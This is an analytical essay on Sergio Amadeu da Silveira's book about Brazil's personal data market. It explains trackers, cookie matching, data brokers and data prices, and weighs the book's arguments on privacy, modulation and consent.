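# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira's "Tudo sobre tod@s": personal data markets, privacy and Brazil's data protection law

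## The author, his earlier research and the ideas the book starts from

*Tudo sobre tod@s: redes digitais, privacidade e venda de dados pessoais* ("Everything about everyone: digital networks, privacy and the sale of personal data") is a short book by the Brazilian sociologist Sergio Amadeu da Silveira. It came out in 2017, in digital form only. The book is about the trade in personal data, including how companies record what people do online, what they make of the records, and who pays for the result. Silveira sees the right to privacy as the main limit on that trade. Brazil had no general data protection law when the book appeared, and gained one, the LGPD, only in August 2018. The "@" in the title is an informal Portuguese spelling that merges the masculine *todos* and the feminine *todas*.

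### The author

Silveira studied social sciences and then political science at the University of São Paulo, and he teaches at the Federal University of ABC, in Greater São Paulo. From 2003 to 2005 he headed the National Institute of Information Technology, a federal agency under the president's chief of staff. Padilha and Facioli (2020), in their email interview *Colonialismo tecnológico ou como podemos resistir ao novo eugenismo digital*, also credit him with a leading part in setting up telecentres (public places with internet access) while Marta Suplicy was mayor of São Paulo. They describe him as active in public debate on privacy and free software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and share).

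He also sat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), where government, business, civil society and researchers hold seats. Padilha and Facioli give two periods of membership, 2003 to 2005 and 2017 to the end of May 2020. CGI.br's *Portaria 3803* (2017) names him as a representative of the scientific and technological community for the second period, three years from 1 June 2017. He served at least one other term, since CGI.br's *Revista .br* lists him among the civil-society members in 2014, in its first issue after Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, was approved.

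Silveira took part in the disputes his book describes. His slides *Militarização das redes, microeconomia do controle e vigilância massiva* (2014) end with instructions to the audience to encrypt everyday communication, confuse the companies that build profiles, spread free software and defend network neutrality. He therefore knows the field from inside, but he is also unlikely to present the data industry's case at its strongest.

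### The book

Edições Sesc São Paulo, the imprint of a social and cultural organisation funded by commerce and service businesses, launched the book in July 2017 at Flip, the literary festival in Paraty. According to Sesc São Paulo (2017), the imprint then had 86 digital titles, only eight of which had no printed version. Jefferson Alves de Lima, who coordinated the digital list, explained that these eight were short and essay-like because people would read them on phones and tablets. This short format helps to explain why much of the empirical detail behind the argument is easier to find in Silveira's 2016 articles. The English edition, *Everything about Every@ne*, which booksellers list under Miranda and Silveira (2017), is also digital-only.

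After *Tudo sobre tod@s*, Silveira edited a series called Digital Democracy for the same publisher. The series opened with Wilson Gomes's *Democracy in the digital world* (2018), and its fifth title was Silveira's own *Democracy and invisible codes* (2019), on algorithms and public opinion. Padilha and Facioli suggest reading Silveira's two books as a continuous work, the first on the data market and the second on politics.

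*Tudo sobre tod@s* has five chapters, which a reader can take in any order:

1. "Sociedades informacionais, capitalismo e controle" (Informational societies, capitalism and control)
2. "Inversão no ecossistema comunicacional" (Inversion in the communication ecosystem)
3. "Opacidade das corporações e transparência da vida cotidiana" (The opacity of corporations and the transparency of everyday life)
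4. "Microeconomia da interceptação de dados" (The microeconomics of data interception)
5. "Modulação e dispositivos de controle" (Modulation and devices of control)

The fullest public summary of the book is a review by Martínez, Damasceno and Macedo (2019), in *Privacidade e redes digitais*. An earlier review by Damasceno (2018), in *Tudo sobre tod@s*, has nearly the same wording, so the two amount to a single, friendly account.

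### Personal data, cookies and trackers

The year before the book, Silveira and two of his postgraduate students at the Federal University of ABC set out the basic vocabulary in *A privacidade e o mercado de dados pessoais* (Silveira, Avelino and Souza, 2016). Following the European Union's 1995 directive, they define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The word "identifiable" widens the definition a good deal, because a record without a name still counts if somebody could work out whose it is.

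They also use a division of personal data into three kinds from a 2011 World Economic Forum report. People volunteer some data, for instance when they fill in a profile on a social network. Companies observe other data, such as the location of a phone in use. They infer the rest, as when a lender calculates a credit score from volunteered and observed data. Inferred data are harder for a person to keep track of than volunteered data, because the person never supplied them and may not know that they exist.

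Much online observation depends on cookies, small files that websites place on visitors' devices, often containing an identification number. The web's basic protocol keeps no record of earlier page requests, so engineers added cookies to let a shop keep track of a customer's basket or a mail service keep its user logged in.

A third-party tracker uses cookies to follow a reader across sites. Suppose a news site reserves space on its page for an outside advertising company. When a reader opens the page, the browser fetches the advertisement from that company's server, which can set its own cookie. Later the reader opens a recipe site that works with the same company. The browser returns the cookie, the company recognises its number, and it now has a record that one device visited both sites. Over thousands of sites, these records become a browsing history held by a company the reader never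 chose to visit.

In *Economia da intrusão e modulação na internet* (2016), Silveira gives the example of DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google acquired in 2007. As people browse, its exchange sorts them into audience segments, or groups with similar profiles, and shows them advertisements it has sold for those profiles. Silveira also quotes the research group Share Lab's list of what the traces people leave online may contain, including the device's internet address, the sites visited and for how long, search queries, location, age, sex, sexual preferences and books bought. What each company holds depends on the service. He calls this kind of business the interception or intrusion economy.

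### Networks that communicate and control

According to Martínez and colleagues, Silveira argues in the first chapter that digital technologies communicate and control at the same time, and that every act of communication creates metadata, or records about the communication itself. His everyday example, as the reviewers describe it, is a phone app that needs access to contacts, call history, files, location, camera and microphone to work properly. Their description is too strong for 2017, when the main phone systems already let people refuse particular permissions, though an app could make refusal inconvenient.

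Silveira's article of May 2016 and the interview of 2020 show where the idea comes from. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, treated communication and control as one problem, because a system steers itself using information about the effects of its own actions. In the interview with Padilha and Facioli, Silveira finds this principle of feedback in TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. The claim is technically reasonable, since a receiving computer confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats whatever went missing. Each device also needs an unambiguous address on the network so that messages can reach it. Silveira argues that this exact control leaves people free to send any content they like. He calls the internet ambivalent because the same control also allows others to follow what people do.

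Silveira borrows an image from the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who compares protocols to a trail of footprints in the snow. Routers, servers and personal computers store this trail, a by-product that Silveira describes as the raw material of a new market. Soon after the web began, companies found that they could offer a service for free and make money from the records its users left behind.

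The political side of the argument draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Michel Foucault had described disciplinary societies, which shaped people inside closed institutions such as schools, factories and prisons. Deleuze thought a looser and more continuous form of power was replacing them, and he called the result the society of control. Silveira and colleagues quote his remark that individuals become "dividuals", beings that can be divided, while masses become samples, data, markets or banks. An advertising segment fits this description closely, because the company needs only the few attributes that place a person in a group, and it can then decide what the group will see. Silveira calls steering people in this way modulation.

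This chain of ideas has a gap because it uses "control" both in the engineer's sense, such as confirming that a packet of data has arrived, and in Deleuze's sense of steering what people want. The first does not produce the second by itself. A network needs addresses to deliver messages, but delivery does not require a company to keep the records for years, join them to records from elsewhere or attach them to a profile. The web can also deliver a page without third-party cookies, for example. Companies chose to build these things because they were profitable. This weakens the suggestion that cybernetic networks are by nature instruments of social control, but it strengthens the book's practical argument, because a law can forbid a business practice much more easily than it can change how a network operates.

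### Attention comes before the sale

To explain why anyone would pay for people's digital footprints, Silveira starts from the Italian sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato, who wrote that a firm today creates "the world where this object exists" before it creates the object. Lazzarato separates the enterprise from the factory. The factory makes the goods, and a firm can do without owning one. The enterprise keeps research, design, marketing and communication, which give a product its meaning and make people want it. Desire and belief therefore come before production, and firms compete partly over taste. Silveira adds that such a firm has to find its likely buyers quickly, among people with thousands of other things to look at, and that it does so by analysing their behaviour.

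As support, he cites a 2011 McKinsey Global Institute report, which warned that the United States alone was short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with strong analytical skills. This is evidence that companies wanted analysts, but Lazzarato's thesis depends on the stronger claim that the analysts' work changes what people desire. The shortage doesn't establish that, because firms may pay for a method because their competitors do.

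The book's second chapter also arrives at the subject of attention, this time through the history of the media. In the age of broadcasting and print, a few owners of channels addressed everyone else. The internet let the audience publish too, which is the "inversion" in the chapter's title. As a result, an economy of diffusion gives way to an economy of attention. In an interview from the previous year, Silveira and Tramontano (2016), *Fortalezas do pensamento não podem ser destruídas por bombas*, Silveira said that it is easy to speak or post a video online but hard to be heard.

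He did not think the inversion made everyone equal. Large media groups moved online and kept more reach than ordinary citizens, although a small group such as WikiLeaks could now publish what the world's most powerful state wanted hidden. He considered the blog era more democratic. Facebook then took control of what its users see, so anyone who wants a large audience must rely on the company's algorithms or pay. This connects the chapter to the data market, because a platform can sell users' attention and use their profiles to decide whose attention to offer to which buyer.

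### What escapes the market

Silveira does not describe the internet as wholly commercial. Martínez and colleagues report that the second chapter points to collaborative and creative uses, such as Wikipedia, peer-to-peer networks (in which users' computers exchange files directly), music sites and internet television. Wikipedia is the clearest non-commercial example because volunteers write it, donations fund it, and it carries no advertising, so it has no need to profile its readers. The music and television examples are less clear, since many of these services depend on subscriptions or advertising.

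The chapter treats network neutrality, the rule that the company that owns the cables must not favour or block traffic according to its content or type, as the condition for this freer side. In Padilha and Facioli's interview, Silveira explains that a telephone company may charge more for a faster connection, but a customer who has bought 20 megabits per second may use them for email, video or anything else. He says the telephone companies wanted something closer to cable television, with a cheap package for email and the web and a more expensive one for sound and video. The book warns that this kind of control would give operators "power over the future of creativity". A volunteer project with no money to pay operators to carry its traffic would have the most to lose.

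However, neutrality binds only the carriers. Facebook can still rank posts as it pleases, which Silveira complained about in 2016, and a neutral network carries a tracker's cookie in the same way as an encyclopaedia article. The rule protects the parts of the internet outside the data market but does not restrict the market itself, so Silveira has to turn to privacy for a way to do that.

### The 2014 tracker study

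Silveira had tried to measure the extent of tracking three years before the book. He presented the results in 2014 at the annual meeting of Anpocs, Brazil's association for postgraduate research in the social sciences, in a paper called "Tecnologias de modulação, economia da intrusão e relações de poder". Both of the 2016 articles summarise it. (The reference list of the first dates the paper to 2012, which cannot be right for a test run in June 2014.)

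The study examined the 100 most visited sites in Brazil on 15 June 2014 using Lightbeam, a Firefox extension that displays the outside sites a page connects to. The 100 sites led to 956 third parties. One site was an exception, but the two articles describe it differently. In the May article, Silveira writes that it had no link with any third-party site. In the November article, Silveira and colleagues write that it installed no cookies on visitors' machines. These descriptions could both be true, but neither implies the other, because a site can set its own cookie without connecting to any other site, or set none and still load an image from another company's server.

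The November article also says that the sites sent their visitors' cookies to the 956 others. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a browser returns a cookie only to the domain that set it. The May article's wording, 956 active third parties, is safer.

The most solid finding is that, on either description, 99 of the 100 sites followed the practice, so a Brazilian who visited only the best-known sites could hardly avoid it. The figure of 956 is a total for the whole sample and gives no average per site, since one tracker may appear on dozens of them. It also counts internet domains rather than companies, and a single firm can own several. Some third parties do ordinary work, such as storing images or supplying a video player, and may build no profiles. In other respects the number is probably too low, because a browser extension cannot detect what a site later passes on from its own servers,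 and this one did not cover phone apps.

Silveira and colleagues add that the sites did not tell users about the cookies or ask them about sharing data with other companies. This matters more to the privacy argument than the total does, and a researcher can check it by opening the pages.

The three researchers conclude that Brazil was well integrated into the world market for personal data. The study supports only the narrower claim that popular Brazilian sites were connected to many outside parties. Lightbeam records that a browser contacted a server, but not what the company behind the server learned, how long it kept the information, whether it could attach a name to it, or whether any money changed hands. To learn about the buying and selling, the researchers began interviewing the people who did it, professionals in Brazilian advertising and marketing, in March 2016.

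## How the personal data market works, according to the book

The fourth chapter of *Tudo sobre tod@s* divides the data market into four layers: collection and storage, processing and mining, analysis and sample formation, and modulation. Martínez and colleagues list the layers but say little about what happens in each. Silveira and colleagues give more detail in their 2016 article, where they present the same layers in the same order and call the division a first approximation. The layers are activities, and a company may specialise in one or work in all four.

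An imagined shopper makes the sequence easier to follow. Renata lives in Campinas, is expecting her first child and wants to buy a pushchair.

### Collection and storage

The first layer includes social networks, search engines, websites, online forms, tracking software, street sensors and mobile phone masts. Companies keep the resulting records or share them with partners under commercial agreements.

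Renata searches Google for pushchairs, reads two reviews and looks at several models on a shop's website, but buys nothing. Google now has her search, and the shop has a list of the models she viewed. A third-party tracker on the review sites, like those in Silveira's 2014 study, adds her visits to its record of that browser. In the afternoon she drives to her mother's house using the navigation app Waze, and her phone sends its location along the way. Silveira and colleagues mention Waze because it had recently begun to show drivers ads for nearby businesses.

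Google and Facebook collect data from people who use their free services. Tail Target, a Brazilian company, collects it on other companies' sites. An interviewee told Silveira and colleagues that one tag, or piece of code, on a client's site was enough to learn visitors' sex, age group, location, interests and lifestyle. Much of this must be inferred. A tag can record that a browser opened three pages about prams, but unless the site passes on registration details, the visitor's age and sex are estimates.

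The same interviewee said that Tail Target reached and categorised more than 100 million Brazilian internet users in real time. That was roughly everyone online in Brazil in 2016. The figure comes from the company's side of the market, and because a tag counts browsers rather than people, someone with a phone, a laptop and an office computer may be counted three times.

### Processing and mining

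In the second layer, companies combine these records with each other and with public data. Data brokers do much of this work. Companies may analyze and resell the same data several times, adding new details each time.

Joining the data requires a workaround, because each company gives Renata's browser its own ID and cannot read another company's cookie. Advertising companies use cookie matching. Suppose the tracker's ID for her browser is 481 and an advertising exchange's ID for it is K7. The tracker's code makes the browser request an invisible image from the exchange, with "481" in the image's address. The browser sends the exchange's cookie, which contains K7, with the request. The exchange stores the two IDs together, and the two companies can then pool what they know about the browser.

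Neither number reveals Renata's name, but something she typed herself, such as an email address, often links them to named records. An interviewee who had handled a drinks company's account at the agency DM9 described promotions in which customers entered their name, email address, mobile number and date of birth on a form. The brand was still using those details for personalised mailings in 2016. If Renata fills in a similar form to get free nappies, a broker can search its own files for the same email address.

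Companies often "hash" the address first, converting it into a string of characters with a fixed formula. Two companies that hash the same address get the same string, so they can find their common customers without showing each other the addresses. Hashing gives some protection against outsiders, but its purpose is to allow this matching.

Serasa Experian is the main Brazilian broker in the article. Serasa was already well known when Experian bought it. *Data Brokers in an Open Society* (Open Society Foundations, 2016) classes credit bureaus as data brokers because they play a broker's role in deciding who gets access to finance, although special rules apply to them. Firms of this type existed well before the internet. In the United States, according to Silveira and colleagues, they collect employment checks, credit histories and records of medicine purchases.

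Facebook had recently made an agreement with Experian that let advertisers select some users by personal and household income. A pushchair maker could therefore target Renata by her income even if she had never told Facebook what she earns. Brokers could stay in the business without that arrangement. In *Recent Facebook Changes* (2018), Experian offered to "enrich" clients' own customer data with income, age, sex, wealth and home ownership, so the data could be combined in the advertiser's files.

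### Analysis and audience segments

The third layer contains corporate marketing departments, the platforms that sell audience segments, and specialists who measure whether advertisements work. Silveira repeats Share Lab's distinction between targeting a page, a group of similar users, and people with a certain browsing history. Targeting a page requires no personal data. For example, a pushchair advertisement in an online parenting magazine will reach Renata without anybody knowing who she is.

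Tail Target offered up to 200 segments, including income, region, type of device and favourite football team. According to Christl and Spiekermann's *Networks of Control*, the US broker Datalogix had over 1,800. Having more segments does not necessarily make them more accurate. Malgieri and Custers's *Pricing Privacy* reports that Acxiom, another large US broker, held an average of 1,500 pieces of information on each person and estimated their accuracy at 50%.

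Facebook also sells lookalike audiences. A pushchair manufacturer gives it a list of its best customers. Facebook finds their accounts, uses software to work out what they have in common, and searches for other users with the same traits. According to Silveira, the data available for this includes what people like, share and delete, whom they block and how often they log in. Renata has never bought anything from the manufacturer, but she may resemble the people who have. The manufacturer can then reach her and several thousand others, but Facebook does not give it their names.

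### Modulation and the sale of the advertisement

The last layer covers selling and the algorithms that select what people see. When Renata opens a news site that evening, the page has an empty advertising space. The site sends an exchange, such as Google's DoubleClick, a description of the space and an identifier for her browser. The exchange forwards these to programs that buy on behalf of advertisers. Each program looks up the identifier, estimates how much she is worth to its client and returns a bid. The winning advertisement appears as the page loads.

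The winner may well be the shop she visited in the morning. Its site put a Google cookie on her computer, so she sees the shop's ads more often on other sites that carry Google ads, a practice marketers call remarketing. Google operates in all four layers here, since it recorded the search, processed the data, formed the segment and sold the space.

An interviewee from BrancoZulu said the agency used remarketing heavily. It preferred ads on other websites to ads in search results because their conversion rate was about 10% higher. The conversion rate is the share of people who go on to buy or do whatever else the advertiser wants. In its own studies, the agency found a conversion rate of 5% across all its work on Google and Facebook.

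### The four interviews

The article quotes four anonymous interviews, all from March 2016. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. This is a sensible way to reach people in a secretive trade, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Four interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and Silveira and colleagues describe their results as initial notes.

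The interview about Unilever gives the least support to the idea of an all-knowing data industry. The company had a database of some 30,000 people but had never analysed it in depth. It had also bought lists from telephone companies and used them to call people for market research, but people did not want to answer, and the interviewee called the work arduous and ineffective. Unilever got better results from research institutes, which paid participants about R$100 each.

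### What the data are worth

Silveira and colleagues cite US prices from the OECD's *Exploring the Economics of Personal Data*, a 2013 survey of methods: $0.50 for an address, $2 for a date of birth, $3 for a driving licence number, $8 for a social security number and $35 for a military record. A bundle of address, birth date, social security number, credit history and military record cost $55. Scholz (2014), in *Putting a price on privacy*, quotes the same five individual prices from the OECD.

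These prices are probably several years older than the OECD paper. *Emerging Markets for RFID Traces*, by Bauer, Fabian and colleagues, reprints part of a May 2006 list with the same prices for the address, birth date, licence and social security number. A credit record is $9 on that list, and adding it to the other items in the OECD's bundle gives $54.50, which rounds to $55. The list came from the Swipe project, whose online calculator, *The Swipe Toolkit*, drew on nine commercial sources, including four of the five US brokers that Silveira and colleagues name. These matches suggest, but do not prove, that the OECD reused Swipe's prices.

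Malgieri and Custers report that the price of a US zip code fell from 50 cents in 2006 to 0.05 cents in 2013. A person's age, sex and location were also worth about 0.05 cents, a car buyer's details 0.21 cents, and a pregnant woman's 11 cents. At these prices, Renata's pregnancy is worth about 220 times as much as her age, sex and location. Some of the fall in price may come from comparing different products, because looking up one named person costs more per record than buying a marketing list in bulk.

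Other estimates divide a company's revenue or stock market value by its number of users or records. The table's figures for 2011 and 2012 are the OECD's, as reported by Silveira and colleagues. The 2014 figure is from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The last two come from *A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (2017) and EPICENTER's *The Shadow Value of Personal Data*.

| Measure | Company | Amount | Date |
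|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue per user | Facebook | US$4.34 | 2011 |
| Annual revenue per record | Experian | US$6.42 | 2011 |
| Annual revenue per user | Facebook | US$9.45 | 2014 |
| Market value per user | Facebook | US$111 | May 2012 |
| Market value per user | Facebook | US$168 | 2017 |
| Market value per user | Facebook | €196.72 | End of 2020 |

Revenue is what a company takes in over a year, while market value is what investors would pay for the whole business, including the profits they expect in later years, so market value must be much larger. EPICENTER confuses the two when it divides €196.72 by twelve and presents €16.39 as a monthly value. The price of a record differs from both, because a broker can sell the same address to many buyers.

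The OECD preferred revenue to market value, which changes with investor sentiment. It also found it interesting that Facebook and Experian earned similar amounts despite their very different businesses, but the comparison shows little because one figure is based on users and the other on records. Neither revenue nor market value separates the value of the data from that of the rest of the company. According to the UN Statistics Division, Facebook had assets of $6.3 billion and a market value of $104 billion when it went public. The data account for some of the gap, along with the software, the brand and the fact that people's friends already used the site.

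The four OECD methods that Silveira and colleagues describe also include the cost of data breaches and prices on illegal markets. They leave out the two that start from the individual: asking people how they value their data, and observing what they pay to protect it. Observing what people pay can give a much higher value. Scholz describes a broadband service from the US company AT&T that cost $70 a month for customers who let it monitor their browsing and $99 for those who refused. Those who refused paid an extra $348 a year for privacy, at a time when Facebook was earning less than $10 a year per user.

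### Selling records and selling audiences

Silveira writes that companies such as Google and Facebook store and sell users' data, "processed and organised in segments". Selling a segment differs from selling the data itself. A broker that sells a list gives the buyer a copy, which the buyer can keep, combine with other lists or lose in a breach. A platform that sells a segment normally shows the advertisement itself and has good reason to keep the file, since an advertiser with the file would not need to come back. Silveira and colleagues say elsewhere in their article that the platforms get most of their income from segmented advertising. Advertising made up 92% of Facebook's revenue in 2014. According to a later OECD text, the vast majority of firms likewise do not trade data, but they may earn money from it indirectly through services such as targeted advertising.

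Although "platforms sell data" is a poor description of the main transaction, some information about users does leave the platform. If a manufacturer shows an advertisement only to pregnant women in Campinas and Renata clicks on it, the manufacturer learns something about her. In a real-time auction, even the losing bidders receive a request about her browser. The Center for Digital Democracy, a US campaign group, argued in *Facebook's Misleading Data and Marketing Policies and Practices* (2013) that Facebook's matching gave advertisers lasting identifiers for individual people, although the company told users that it would not give advertisers their information without consent.

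Brazil's best-known dispute since 2018 concerns the sale of actual records. In 2020, public prosecutors in the Federal District sued Serasa Experian, the company cited in the 2016 article as Brazil's example of a data broker, and the case led to the suspension of its sales of personal data. *Data brokers e a comercialização de dados pessoais* (Silva, 2025) treats the case as a reason to understand what brokers do.

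Silva also examines Tools for Humanity, which offered people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. The company collected the data directly from them, so it belongs in the first layer and is not a broker in the usual sense. The case shows how far collection had moved beyond browsing histories, since people can delete a cookie or change an email address but cannot replace their irises.

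### How strong is modulation?

Martínez and colleagues report that, in the book's fifth chapter, Silveira distinguishes technologies that affect decisions people already face from those that create new wants. He expects that predictive technologies will eventually influence what people consider indispensable, and writes that we have been put in a "digital cage".

According to the reviewers, Silveira uses Pokémon Go, the 2016 phone game in which players walk through real streets to catch imaginary creatures, to show what play can do for the data market. The game is a good example of data collection, because it cannot work without the player's location and people enjoy supplying it. It also shows that software can influence where people physically go. Its developer sold sponsored locations, so a business could pay to bring players to its door. But the game is weak evidence for Silveira's claim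 that successful modulation "depends on the precise analysis of the people who will be modulated", because it draws players to a place by putting something there that they want to catch, which requires very little knowledge of each player.

Acxiom's 50% accuracy and the way agencies measure success are both problems for the same claim. If 1,000 people see the shop's remarketing advertisement and 50 of them buy a pushchair, the conversion rate is 5%, like BrancoZulu's. But Renata was looking for a pushchair before she saw the advertisement. If 45 of the 50 would have bought one from the shop anyway, the advertisement changed five decisions out of 1,000. Conversion rates are especially likely to overstate the effect of remarketing because it selects people who have already shown an interest. Lookalike audiences have a milder form of the same problem.

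Silveira notes that Facebook can measure how well its advertisements work because it has the data on views and clicks, but this also means that the seller provides the evidence for its own product. A click shows that somebody noticed an advertisement, but not what they would have done without it. Finding that out requires withholding the advertisement from a random part of the audience and comparing the two groups, and the interviews don't describe such a test.

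The market's growth also does not show how far advertising controls people's decisions, since advertising can be profitable when it persuades hardly anyone. If it costs R$10 to show an advertisement to 1,000 people and the shop makes R$100 on a pushchair, one extra sale for every 5,000 people covers the cost twice over. That rate is far from control, but across Tail Target's 100 million users it would still mean 20,000 changed decisions, and the companies would have collected data on all 100 million.

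## Why the book defends privacy against the data market

The third chapter of *Tudo sobre tod@s* is about how companies justify collecting data on so many people. According to Martínez and colleagues, the main hypothesis is that the data market grows as privacy declines. A company has to know people to match its offers to their tastes, and this is easier when they can keep less to themselves.

The chapter illustrates the scale of the internet with a comparison from 2014, when the network carried as much data in eight minutes as every film ever made contains. But traffic is a poor measure of lost privacy because much of it is video, and a streamed film takes up gigabytes while the record of who watched it takes up one line. Silveira's 2014 count of trackers is better evidence, though a single count cannot show that privacy has declined.

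### Secrecy for companies, transparency for everyone else

According to the reviewers, Silveira finds four claims in what people say against privacy:

- Privacy is dead and has lost its meaning in the present day.
- Society's security depends on protecting the areas in which government operates.
- Companies cannot be transparent, because competition would destroy their markets.
- Science advances only if research and technology stay secret, with closed source code.

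Taken together, these claims imply that individuals should accept exposure while governments, companies and laboratories keep their secrets. Silveira calls this an inversion in his May 2016 article. He writes that a growing number of consultants and executives describe privacy as dead or as a nineteenth-century right, while Google, Oracle and Facebook keep their code and meetings closed and encrypt their strategic secrets. He doesn't name any of the executives, but Scott McNealy, the head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told reporters in 1999 that people had "zero privacy" and should get over it.

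A company could reply that the two kinds of secrecy have different purposes. If Google published its exact formula for ranking pages, rivals could copy it and spammers could exploit it. Personal privacy protects the freedom to live without being constantly watched, so a person can consistently defend trade secrets and care little about privacy. Silveira also exaggerates when he says that these companies have no transparency. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and Silveira and colleagues use a chart of Google's income based on the company's own financial tables.

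The claim about science is the easiest to reject, because Linux, whose source code anyone can read, runs much of the internet, including the servers of Google and Facebook.

Silveira gives a better reason for treating companies and people differently in his 2020 interview with Padilha and Facioli. Nobody outside the platforms knows how their algorithms decide what users see, and he argues that democracy cannot coexist with so much corporate opacity and power. A platform's secrets can affect an election, whereas one user's rarely affect more than a few people. This argument doesn't require companies to publish everything, because a regulator could inspect a ranking system in confidence and keep the trade secret intact.

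### Does privacy shelter criminals?

According to the reviewers, supporters of the campaign against privacy also appeal to public safety, saying that digital privacy creates dark alleys where criminals can hide. The reviewers record no reply from Silveira. *Privacidade como ameaça à segurança pública* (Bezerra, 2016) examines the same argument in statements by President Barack Obama, his director of national intelligence and the Brazilian deputies behind a parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime. Bezerra calls this moral entrepreneurship, a sociologist's term for campaigning to have some behaviour treated as deviant.

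Silveira's other texts contain material for an answer. He and his colleagues write that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights made privacy a basic right in 1948, but that governments soon put reasons of state ahead of such rights during the Cold War. In the 2020 interview he cites Edward Snowden's 2013 revelation that the US National Security Agency had spied on ordinary people and on two heads of government, Dilma Rousseff and Angela Merkel. Neither leader was a criminal suspect, so the example shows that surveillance can extend well beyond crime. It doesn't address the case of a police officer who has a judge's order for one suspect's records. Privacy laws generally allow that kind of search, and a defender of privacy can accept it while opposing the collection of everybody's records in advance.

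### What Silveira means by privacy

The November 2016 article begins with the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who in 1890 defined privacy as a right to be left alone. They wanted a legal defence against journalists and the newly invented portable cameras. Silveira and colleagues infer that the idea of privacy changes as the technology used to invade it changes.

*Tudo sobre tod@s* then turns to the mathematician Eric Hughes, whose 1993 *Cypherpunk's Manifesto* defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively to the world. Hughes thought people should secure this power themselves by encrypting their messages, rather than rely on the goodwill of states and corporations.

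His definition suits the data market better. Nobody enters Renata's home when she looks at pushchairs online. She is happy for the shop to know what she viewed, but may not want her employer to learn that she is pregnant. Her privacy depends on being able to tell the shop and not her employer. Encryption gives her only part of that power. It protects a message on its way to the shop, but she needs a rule that binds the shop to stop it from keeping the contents or passing them on.

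Silveira also draws on the US law professor Julie Cohen, who argues that companies that collect data without people's knowledge or consent treat the data as if they were in the public domain. In her view, this makes taking the data seem natural and gives the "data refineries" a privileged legal position. A person's browsing history, for example, counts as free raw material, but the profile a company builds from it is a protected business asset. Cohen adds that people who lose control of their data also lose some of their ability to choose their own commercial, social and political course.

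The comparison with oil encourages the same way of thinking. Silveira and colleagues open their article with a 2009 remark by Meglena Kuneva, then the European commissioner for consumers, that personal data are "the new oil of the internet". By 2020 Silveira had rejected the comparison, telling Padilha and Facioli that data do not grow on trees and that somebody must design a way to collect them. His example was his Brazilian identity number, which he was not born with and which state officials invented. This makes Cohen's point more persuasive, since a company that designs a system to record people has done more than find data that already existed.

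### Harm without persuasion

Silveira and colleagues expect the data market to give companies more power than citizens, and they warn of discrimination. They quote the law professor Lori Andrews, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2012 that an insurer might refuse someone health cover because of a Google search about an illness. A bank might give a customer a lower credit limit because of their race, sex, postcode or choice of websites, even if they had always paid on time.

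Andrews says that these things might happen, but the quotation does not show how often they do. The risk does not depend on modulation, the less certain part of Silveira's theory, because an insurer can refuse Renata without changing what she wants. Errors also matter more here than in advertising. If a broker wrongly lists her as a smoker, an advertiser wastes a few cents, but she may pay a higher premium for years and never find out why.

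### The case for using the data

Supporters of the data market argue that data helps buyers and sellers find each other without long searches or mass advertising. A buyer may not know which shops sell what she wants, and the shops may not know she is looking for it, a problem economists call information asymmetry. As Silveira and colleagues summarise the OECD's position, companies use data to serve customers better, make transactions more efficient and improve products. Data can also reveal broad trends in health, transport and security. The World Economic Forum called its 2011 report on personal data *The Emergence of a New Asset Class*.

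Revenue from data also funds services that are free to use, so a student with no bank card can use the same search engine as a banker. Silveira and colleagues cite a 2010 IBM report for the business side of this argument. According to the report, growth in digital services had not made up for what traditional media had lost, and companies needed new income.

Silveira and colleagues respond partly by saying that the OECD talks like the corporations and pays little attention to social consequences. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that the benefits aren't real. Silveira is more generous in his May article, where he calls the benefits obvious and mentions better-suited products, easier work and study, city services that use sensors, and Waze, which helps drivers arrive faster and use less fuel. He and his colleagues also quote the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman admitting that Amazon's recommendations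 usually tempt him.

If markets work better when both sides are well informed, as the efficiency argument holds, customers should know more about sellers too. The shop may know Renata's browsing history and estimated income, while she doesn't know whether it used them to choose her offer. Collecting more data about her can then widen the asymmetry it was supposed to reduce. Silveira's charge of inversion is therefore justified here even if one accepts the efficiency argument.

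### Is there a direct trade-off?

Silveira sees a conflict between privacy and the data market. He argues that the more firmly the law establishes privacy, the more it slows unlimited collection, the matching of records and the sale of profiles. For unlimited collection, this is almost true by definition, but it is less clear that stronger privacy must shrink the whole market or take away its benefits.

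Some data collection serves no purpose the user would recognise. *Dados pessoais e direito à privacidade* (2021), from the São Paulo business school Insper, describes websites that ask for a visitor's ethnicity and marital status before they will release a technical report. Removing those questions would increase privacy without making the report worse. Advertising can also work with less data, for instance by matching ads to pages instead of people. Waze needs data on how fast cars are moving along a road, but not a permanent history of each driver's journeys.

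A privacy rule may even help the largest companies. If the law forbids websites from sharing data with outsiders, a small tracking company loses its business, while Google still sees what people type into its search box. Advertisers might then move their money to Google. The European Union had a data protection directive from 1995, yet Google and Facebook both grew large there. How much a law restrains the market depends on which practices it restricts and whether anyone enforces it.

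### What consent can and cannot do

In the May article, Silveira asks whether companies may use personal data only with express consent, whether they need consent for each tracking cookie, and whether they must offer a version of the service to people who refuse. The last question matters because consent means little without a real alternative. Insper complains that some companies constantly change their privacy policies and that others let people browse only if they accept every term.

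The lawyer Bioni (2019) devotes much of *Proteção de dados pessoais* to the limits of consent. He argues that complex flows of information and people's cognitive limits get in the way of a genuine decision. He draws on research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon on how people understand the system, from Berkeley on a technological arms race in which trackers defeat users' attempts at control, and from the University of Pennsylvania on people who give in because they have so little power.

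Reading a privacy policy for each of the 956 third parties in Silveira's tracker study, at ten minutes apiece, would take 159 hours, or about four working weeks. Even if shared ownership cut the number of policies to a quarter, the reading would take a full working week.

Bioni keeps consent but looks for ways to improve it, including technical tools such as Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking sites not to track the user. Sites can ignore the request. He also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual privacy, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. By this standard, a doctor may send Renata's blood test to a laboratory, because patients expect that, but not to a pushchair manufacturer. Bioni also argues for limits on how far people can bargain away rights over their data.

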